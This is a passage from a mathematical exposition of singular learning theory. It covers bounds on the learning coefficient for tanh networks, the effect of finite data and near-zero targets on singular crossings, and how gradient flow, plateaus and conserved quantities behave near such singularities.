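Kurumadani's 2026 bound applies to many more networks, including ones with several inputs and outputs and other analytic activations. The 2024 formula and its extensions cover only smooth points of the true set, and for some networks they give values far above the known λ. The new bound holds at crossing points where each redundant unit is either blank or a copy of a working unit, with the copy's output weight set to zero.

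Kurumadani interprets the bound as a shopping problem. For H tanh units with one input, one output and the zero target, the shop sells one item at each of the prices 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, which are the powers in the series of tanh. The customer has a budget of H, the number of input weights, and wants at most H items, one for each output weight. The customer buys the cheapest items first and may buy part of an item. The number of items bought, including any fraction, is an upper bound for 2λ.

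The upper bound on 2λ is the number of items, counting fractions, that fit into a capacity of H, the number of units, when items of sizes 1, 3, 5 and so on are added in order. With two units, the first item fits along with a third of the second, so 2λ is at most 4/3. With 128 units, the first 11 items take up 121, and the remaining 7 hold 7/23 of the next. That makes about 11.30 items, so λ is at most about 5.65. The first i odd numbers add up to i², and the rule reproduces the formula of Aoyagi and Watanabe for every H.

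If the target needs some units, the budget is the number of redundant units, and the Fisher rank is added to the number of items. For a one-unit target and a network with one redundant unit, the rank at the relevant points is 2:

- At (2, 1, 0, 0) the redundant unit is blank. The prices are 1, 3, 5 and so on, a budget of 1 buys one item, and 2λ is at most 3.
- At (2, 1, 0, 1) the redundant unit copies the target's input weight. The prices are now 2, 3, 4 and so on, because the first-order effect of changing that weight is one the working unit can already produce. A budget of 1 buys half an item, and 2λ is at most 5/2.

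These are the values 3/2 and 5/4 found above. Copies give the smaller bound for up to eight redundant units. With nine, the two bounds are equal, because the item sizes 1, 3 and 5 for blank units and 2, 3 and 4 for copies both add up to 9. From ten onwards, blank units give the smaller bound. With ten, the remainder of 1 covers a seventh of the next item for blank units, which has size 7, but a fifth of the next item for copies, which has size 5.

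For one input and tanh units, the smaller of the two bounds equals the λ that Aoyagi had already found. Kurumadani's proof guarantees equality only if a certain matrix has full rank for every nonzero choice of the redundant input weights. With two tanh units and the zero target, the matrix loses rank when b₁ = 0, b₂ = 0 or b₂ = ±b₁, so it is Aoyagi's result, not Kurumadani's proof, that shows 2/3 is exact. In other networks the bound can be too high. For a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs that learns the zero function, the bound is 2, while the exact value is 3/2.

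### The value in "Learning zero"

Exact values of λ are easy to get wrong, as a blog post about this example shows. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* considers 128 tanh units without biases, with 256 weights, normally distributed inputs and the zero target. (SLT is singular learning theory, the theory built on Watanabe's theorem.) The post put λ at 64. If all output weights are zero, the 128 input weights are free and K rises quadratically in the other 128 directions, which gives 128/2. The post mentioned other sets of true settings of the same dimension, but concluded that they do not lower λ.

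Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, commented that a known upper bound is much smaller. The post's author agreed and said the value of half the width had come from memory. The formula for H units gives 260/46, or about 5.65. Normal inputs do not change this, because K is still comparable to the same sum of squares of the coefficients g_k.

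The local λ is 64 at a typical setting with zero output weights, but the post mistakes this for the smallest local λ. The same reasoning already fails with two units, where it gives 1 instead of 2/3. The post also says that K has no curvature in any direction, which is true at the origin but not at a typical setting with zero output weights, where the Fisher matrix has rank 128.

The number 64 belongs to a different learning problem, in which the input weights are fixed at random values and only the output weights are trained. Watanabe's 2026 paper compares this with training all the weights. With the input weights fixed, the model is regular, with a single true setting, and its expected prediction error for 128 units is about 64/n. Training all 256 weights gives about 5.65/n, so the model with twice as many trainable weights has less than a tenth of the error once n is large enough. The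 post is mainly about how large n has to be, and its author maintained that the correction did not affect that argument.

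## Whether the crossing matters in practical training

So far the target has been exactly the zero function or one hidden unit, and K has been an average over all inputs. Real targets are rarely that simple, data sets are finite, and most people train networks by gradient descent instead of Bayesian averaging. Each of these differences removes the exact crossing or makes it hard to reach. The calculations below show how much of the crossing's effect remains.

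### Targets that are almost zero

Take one tanh unit without biases and let the target be a nearly straight line with a small slope ε. While the input weight is small,

K ≈ (ab − ε)²/6.

The cross ab = 0 has become the smooth hyperbola ab = ε, much as it did for the ReLU unit. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* raises the general objection that a singular loss is unstable, meaning that a slight change usually destroys the singularity. The post compares being singular to being a polynomial, since most continuous functions are not polynomials, although polynomials approximate them well.

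The region of low loss changes much less than the set where the loss is zero. With n data points, a Bayesian learner gives substantial probability to weights with K below about 1/n. Here that means |ab − ε| ≤ δ, where δ = √(6/n). If δ is larger than ε, this region contains the origin and all four arms of the cross. The table gives the region's area in the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1.

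| n | δ | Area for ε = 0 | Area for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.1 | 1.321 | 1.319 |
| 15,000 | 0.02 | 0.393 | 0.382 |
| 60,000 | 0.01 | 0.224 | 0.196 |
| 6,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0316 | 0.0184 |

Up to about 15,000 data points, the two areas differ by less than 3%. Beyond about n = 6/ε², which is 60,000 here, the region splits into two strips along the hyperbola. Its area is then close to 4δ ln(1/ε), so the logarithmic factor from the crossing remains but no longer grows with n.

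This formula ignores the curvature of tanh, which matters once there is enough data. For the target 0.01 tanh(x), the best straight line has a loss of about 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, so it takes about 17 million data points to distinguish the target from the line. Below the roughly 84,000 data points found earlier, the weights that fit the data well look like a cross. Between there and about 17 million they look like a hyperbola, and after that like the two isolated true settings.

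The same happens with two units. The target tanh(1.1x) + tanh(0.9x) needs both units, but the one-unit network 2 tanh(x) approximates it with a loss of about 0.000005. Ruling out every one-unit network requires at least 200,000 data points.

### A target that approaches zero as data accumulate

Watanabe and Amari studied the transition in the model a(b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N e_N(x)) introduced earlier, now with e₁, …, e_N orthonormal. Their target shrinks like 1/√n, so that its divergence from the zero function is s²/(2n) for fixed s. They compared the expected error of Bayesian prediction with N/(2n), the error of ordinary linear regression on the same functions.

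At s = 0 the error is only 1/(2n). What happens as s grows depends on N, the number of input weights:

- With N = 2, the error is larger than that of regression once s exceeds 2.8.
- With N = 3, it is larger only for s between 3.8 and 6.8.
- With N of 4 or more, it is smaller for every s.

They computed these curves numerically for N from 2 to 6. For large s they also derived the expansion

2n × error ≈ N − (N − 1)(N − 3)/s²,

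whose correction changes sign at N = 3. The journal version, Watanabe and Amari (2003), in *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities*, states the same condition: singularities can raise the error only if there are at most three weights from the inputs to the hidden units.

The prior can help explain this. The regression coefficients are the products w_j = ab_j, and a smooth prior on a and b gives w a density that grows like 1/‖w‖^(N−1) near zero. With one input weight, and a and b uniform on [−1, 1], the density of w = ab is ½ ln(1/|w|), the same logarithm that appeared for the cross. Amari and colleagues note more generally that a smooth prior on the weights puts infinite density on the functions of smaller networks. The learner is therefore biased towards zero, which helps when the target is zero or close to it but can hurt when the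 target is a moderate distance away.

Two standard statistical tools also fail in this range. In a regular model, training error and prediction error deviate from the noise level by equal and opposite amounts, so one can estimate prediction error from training error. Near the singular set, the deviations are no longer equal and opposite. Model selection by free energy chooses the zero function with probability approaching 1 for every fixed s, even where the larger model predicts better. With N = 4 and s = 3, for example, the zero function has error 9/(2n), and the larger model has less than 4/(2n).

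The theorem requires N ≥ 2, so it doesn't cover the one-input cross, and the model is linear in b. Still, it makes the answer to the first doubt more precise. A target near the singular case shares much of its behaviour, though this doesn't always help the learner.

### What finite data do to the true set

The weights that fit a single data point (x₁, y₁) exactly satisfy a tanh(bx₁) = y₁. If y₁ is not zero, these weights form a pair of smooth curves, a = y₁/tanh(bx₁), one for each sign of b. The cross appears only if y₁ = 0, which has probability zero when the outputs contain normal noise. With any number of units, the zero-loss set is still smooth if y₁ is not zero, because at least one unit must contribute to the output at x₁, and changing that unit's output weight changes the output to first order.

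A one-unit network usually cannot fit two data points. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, it can fit both only if y₂/y₁ lies strictly between 1 and 2, and then there are exactly two solutions. For larger networks, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Cooper that gives the dimension of the set of global minima in terms of the sample size when the data are generic.

So the exact crossing is absent from almost every finite data set. To see what replaces it, let the target be zero, and let m be the average of x_i y_i over the data. For small weights, the loss on the data is approximately

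(ab − 3m)²/6 + a constant.

This is the loss for a perturbed target with slope ε = 3m. Because of the noise, 3m is random, with standard deviation √(3/n), about 0.055 for 1,000 data points. As n grows, the hyperbola approaches the cross, but the learner's resolution δ = √(6/n) becomes finer at the same rate. On average, n times the loss differs by only ½ between the hyperbola and the cross, for any n. The data therefore never provide strong evidence against the cross, and this difference is part of the bounded random term in the free energy formula.

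### How much data the limit needs

*Learning zero* makes a stronger version of the finite-data objection. The learning coefficient λ describes the limit of infinite n. Its finite-n counterpart, λ̂, is n times the average of K over weights with density proportional to e^(−nK) times the prior. Although λ̂ approaches λ as n grows, the paper argues that it comes close to λ only at sample sizes no one will ever have.

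The post expands the function of the 128-unit tanh network described earlier in Hermite polynomials. These are orthonormal for normal inputs, so the loss is a sum of squared coefficients. The squares fall roughly exponentially in √k, where k is the degree. When the input weights lie between −1 and 1, this rule gives a square of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for k = 101, apart from slowly varying factors. A term far below 1/n has no noticeable effect on the posterior, so only about (log n)² terms matter at sample size n, and each contributes at most ½ to λ̂.

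If these terms varied independently, λ̂ would grow like (log n)² and the free energy like (log n)³, until λ̂ levelled off at its limit. The post calls this an ansatz, not a proof, and tests it by sampling weights at a range of n. The measured λ̂ grew roughly like (log n)², but the post warns that sampling is unreliable at large n, so the measurement could be wrong.

The post extrapolated its curve to a limit of 64. The correct value is 5.65, so the curve has much less far to rise. A rough count suggests that the objection survives anyway. In the argument that produced the formula for λ, all input weights shrink to a size of about n^(−1/(4i+2)), where i is the whole part of √H. The limit describes the network only once this size is well below 1. For it to reach ½,

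- two units need n = 2⁶ = 64,
- ten units need n = 2¹⁴ ≈ 16,000,
- 128 units need n = 2⁴⁶ ≈ 7 × 10¹³.

The small constants in the Taylor series of tanh raise these numbers further. The post makes an exception for models with around 20 parameters, which fits the figure for ten units.

In the comments, Gerraty accepted that the argument probably still works for tanh but objected to extending it to other activations, because it depends on λ growing with the width. In a two-layer linear network, λ can be independent of the width, and then so is a lower bound on the necessary sample size. Gerraty thought that some ReLU networks probably behave the same way. The post's author agreed about linear networks and said the same of activations whose Taylor series have large gaps. Another commenter pointed out that the theory makes two separate idealisations, replacing the data by their average and letting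 n go to infinity, the second of which is the one the objection is about.

For a single unit, one can calculate λ̂ directly. With K = a²b²/6 and a uniform prior on the square, it is very nearly

λ̂ = ½ − 1/(ln n + 0.17).

This gives λ̂ = 0.359 at n = 1,000 and 0.429 at a million, and λ̂ comes within 1% of ½ only at about 10⁸⁷ data points. By the post's standard, even the two-weight cross fails badly. For a single line, with K = b²/6, λ̂ is already almost exactly ½ at n = 1,000, so the whole shortfall comes from the crossing, through the multiplicity m = 2. The limit may be out of reach at realistic sample sizes, but the crossing affects λ̂ more at those sizes than in the limit.

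Recent work on measuring λ in trained networks takes this into account. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses a toy model with multiplicity 2 and describes its convergence as logarithmically slow. One can also estimate λ from the variance of the loss instead of its mean, but the two estimates agree only in the limit. For the cross at n = 1,000, the variance estimate is 0.339. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) notes that the effective coefficient at finite n can vary with the sampling temperature, particularly in deep learning, and proposes an estimator that corrects for the curvature. Such estimates describe the loss at a chosen scale and are not exact invariants of a singularity.

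### Where gradient descent stops

The third doubt is that training may never go near a crossing. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For K = a²b²/6 it follows

da/dt = −ab²/3 and db/dt = −a²b/3.

Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b makes their right-hand sides equal, so a² − b² stays constant. Training that starts at (1, 0.5) therefore keeps a² − b² = 0.75 and ends at (0.866, 0), well away from the crossing at the origin. With the exact tanh loss, a ends at about 0.859 instead. Training reaches the crossing only if it starts with |a| = |b|, which has probability zero for a random start.

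Training runs that end at the crossing approach it slowly. Starting from (1, 1), both weights equal 1/√(1 + 2t/3) at time t, so the loss eventually falls like 3/(8t²). Starting from (1, 0.5), the run ends away from the crossing, and the loss falls exponentially, like e^(−t/2). At t = 50, the losses are 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻¹³, respectively.

The crossing also slows down paths that miss it. The loss eventually decays at the rate (2/3)|a² − b²|, which is small for any start near a diagonal. At this rate, a path starting from (1, 0.99) takes about 75 time units to reduce the loss by a factor of e. If the initial weights are all small, |a² − b²| is also small, so every path is slow.

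With a target of slope ε, the conserved quantity is the same, but the origin becomes a saddle, where the matrix of second derivatives of K has eigenvalues ε/3 and −ε/3. A path that comes close to the origin escapes along the diagonal a = b. Its distance from the origin grows by a factor of e every 3/ε time units, or every 300 units for ε = 0.01, and the loss stays near ε²/6 while the path is close to the origin. The crossing can therefore produce a plateau, a long stretch of training with almost no progress, even though it is not a true setting for this target.

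### Slow convergence to a split unit

Two units can learn a one-unit target by splitting it, and this is slow for a wide range of starts. For the target 2 tanh(x), take equal output weights and let u be half the difference between the two input weights. Most of the loss disappears quickly, as the total output weight and the average input weight adjust. What is left is proportional to u⁴, so u follows

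du/dt = −cu³

for a positive constant c. Each halving of u takes four times as long as the one before. The quartic coefficient of about 0.05 found earlier implies that c is at most 0.1. Going from u = 0.1 to u = 0.05 therefore takes at least 1,500 time units.

Amari and colleagues found the same cubic law for a mixture of two normal distributions when the data come from a single one. Here u is the distance between the two centres, and the mixing proportion changes at a rate of order u⁴, so it hardly moves. If the data do come from two distributions, u instead moves away from 0 exponentially. *Dynamics of learning in multilayer perceptrons near singularities* (Cousseau, Ozeki and Amari, 2008) derives explicit trajectories for networks whose target lies on the singular set, and simulations agreed with them. Ordinary gradient descent was extremely slow in this case.

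It is less clear whether such paths drift towards a crossing. On a split line, the crossings are the points where one of the two output weights is zero. Amari and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Park, Inoue and Okada in which trajectories approached these points. In the flow for 2 tanh(x), unequal output weights of the same sign also drift towards a crossing. But the total drift is proportional to the square of the initial difference between the input weights, so a path that starts close to the split line normally stops before reaching the crossing.

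### Plateaus with richer targets

Most of the evidence on plateaus concerns targets that the smaller network cannot represent. For these targets, the split lines no longer consist of true weights, but Fukumizu and Amari proved that splitting a unit of the best smaller network still gives a line of critical points.

They also determined which of these points can trap gradient descent. This depends on a symmetric matrix with one row for each input weight and bias of the split unit. If the matrix is positive definite, the points where both copies' output weights have the original sign are local minima, and all others are saddles. If it is negative definite, the local minima are instead the points where one copy's output weight has the opposite sign. The points where one copy's output weight is zero are saddles in both cases. If the matrix has eigenvalues of both signs, every point on the line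 is a saddle.

The end points are the crossings of the split line with lines of idle settings. A short calculation shows why the behaviour changes there. Let p be the small output weight of one copy and v the amount by which its input weight differs from the other's. After the other unit has adjusted, the loss near the crossing differs from its value on the line by about

½Dpv²,

where D is a constant that depends on the target. For p on one side of zero this is never negative. On the other side, any nonzero v lowers the loss. In training, the crossing marks the place where a trap turns into an exit.

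Fukumizu and Amari tested this in two simulations. In the first, they trained two logistic units without biases on 100 noisy examples of 2σ(x) − σ(4x), where σ is the logistic function. With one input and no bias, the matrix is a single number, so local minima exist whenever that number is nonzero. They split the best single unit equally in two and tried a million random points nearby, all of which had a higher loss.

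The second simulation used three tanh units with two inputs, and a target that needed all three units. They started training close to a local minimum made by splitting and used one example at a time. The error stayed on a plateau until about 50,000 passes through the data and then dropped suddenly. They explain the drop by the randomness of the updates, which they say moves the weights along the flat segment and past its end. They found definite matrices only for some data sets and starting points, so the simulation shows that such traps exist, but not that they are common.

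In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained networks of one to five hidden units on a function of two inputs. Without biases, 10% to 30% of runs ended at local minima on split lines. With biases, almost none did, which makes sense because the larger matrix is less likely to be definite. At the end points of the segment, some eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives met at zero and changed sign, as the formula ½Dpv² suggests.

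But they found another kind of flat region next to the split lines, which training reached with substantial probability in every data set they tried, with biases included. The input weights of two units approach each other while their output weights grow without bound in opposite directions, and the loss keeps falling very slowly. A small example of such a pair is

5 tanh(1.1x) − 5 tanh(0.9x),

which is close to the derivative of tanh(bx) with respect to b at b = 1. At x = 1 the pair returns 0.4210 and the derivative is 0.4200. In the limit, the two units produce a function that no finite weights can give exactly. Martinelli and colleagues call these regions channels to infinity, and they warn that a channel looks like an ordinary flat minimum unless one inspects the weights. More channels appeared for rougher targets, and the losses reached in them were similar to those at other minima.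 In practice, then, the region beside a split line may matter more than the line itself.

*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) extends the classification to one unit split into any number of copies, for smooth activations and one output. Splitting a saddle gives only saddles. Splitting a nondegenerate local minimum gives either a mixture of local minima and saddles or saddles alone. So, apart from degenerate cases, when the narrower network is stuck at a local minimum, the wider one has saddles at the same loss from which it can descend. Zhang and colleagues prove that a critical point is a saddle whenever one of its output weights is zero, provided the smaller network does not already fit the data. This is because changing that unit's input weight leaves the loss the same but generally makes the gradient nonzero.

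### Getting off a plateau

Amari and colleagues traced plateaus to a difference in speed. In their cone model, with its tip at the zero mean, the distance ξ from the tip changes quickly and the angle θ changes at a rate proportional to ξ. They started at ξ = 1.5 and θ = 150°, with the target at ξ = 1 and θ = 0. The path first drops towards the curve ξ = (1 + cos θ)/2, which at 150° is only 0.067 from the tip. It then turns slowly towards the target because ξ is small, and the loss shows a clear plateau. They also described simulations by Inoue and colleagues in which the input weights of two hidden units first came together and later separated.

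Their remedy is the natural gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. Near the tip, the angle then changes at a rate proportional to 1/ξ instead of ξ, and the plateau disappears from their simulations. The method takes a lot of computation because the matrix depends on the input distribution and has to be inverted.

In 2010, Mizutani and Dreyfus, in *An analysis on negative curvature induced by singularity in multi-layer neural-network learning*, instead recommended escaping along directions in which the loss curves downwards. The full matrix of second derivatives can reveal these directions, but the Fisher matrix alone cannot, because it has no negative eigenvalues. They proved that when two units have equal input weights, the full matrix has a negative eigenvalue whenever the loss has a nonzero slope in the direction of certain hidden weights. Similarly,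 at the origin of the one-unit network with target slope ε, the Fisher matrix is zero but the loss has curvature −ε/3 along the diagonal.

Mizutani and Dreyfus discuss a classification problem with three data points, on which earlier authors had reported that gradient descent gets stuck. They found a straight path from the supposed trap to a solution, along which the error falls all the way. At the start, this path is perpendicular to the direction of steepest descent, so gradient descent does not find it. Their examples are all tiny, and computing second derivatives explicitly is practical only for small and medium-sized networks. They also discuss a line of saddles where second derivatives show no negative curvature and higher derivatives are necessary.

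### The set that gradient flow preserves

*Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) uses *singular* in yet another sense. For each hidden ReLU unit, gradient flow conserves the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing ones. The initial weights fix these differences, and the paper calls the set of all weights that share them the invariant set. This set does not depend on the target or the data.

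For one unit without biases, the invariant set is b² − a² = constant. This is a smooth hyperbola unless the constant is zero, when it becomes the two diagonals a = b and a = −b. The diagonals cross at the origin, as do the two axes that make up the true set ab = 0. Training moves along the invariant set and can end at points in the true set.

In general, the singular points of the invariant set are settings where zero weights cut some hidden units off from both the inputs and the outputs. Nurisso and colleagues prove that if the starting weights are independent and continuously distributed, then with probability 1 the invariant set has no singular points. Even from a specially chosen start, gradient flow cannot reach a singular point in finite time, and if it starts at a singular point, the disconnected units never reconnect. The path from (1, 1) above also doesn't reach a singular point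 in finite time, since its weights shrink forever without becoming zero. These results support the third doubt, but only for crossings at which a unit is completely disconnected. A setting such as (0.866, 0) is on the true set but is not a singular point of the invariant set.

The invariant set can also prevent training from reaching the target. Suppose the target is 2 ReLU(x) and training starts at (a, b) = (−1, 0.5). The target requires a to be positive, but a² − b² stays at 0.75, so a can never cross zero. The weights end at about (−0.866, 0), where the loss is 1/3. Nurisso and colleagues prove in general when an invariant set is disconnected in this way, for any feedforward arrangement of ReLU units. In one of their experiments, changing a single starting weight from 1 to √3 connected the set and allowed the network to learn its target.

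These conservation laws hold exactly only for gradient flow on an unpenalised loss. They hold approximately for finite steps, and they do not hold for the Adam optimiser. Penalties on the weights have the largest effect. If we add ½μ(a² + b²) to the loss a²b²/6, for any μ > 0, then a² − b² decays like e^(−2μt) and the crossing, at the origin, becomes the only minimum. Every path then converges to it, whereas almost none did without the penalty.

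Larger networks trained on real data do not always behave like this simple case. Nurisso and colleagues trained ReLU networks on a breast cancer data set with several penalties. A penalty designed to favour singular points disconnected about 18 of the 20 hidden units in one network, and a penalty on the absolute values of the weights had a similar effect. With the squared penalty, all the units stayed active, possibly because each still contributed a little to the fit.
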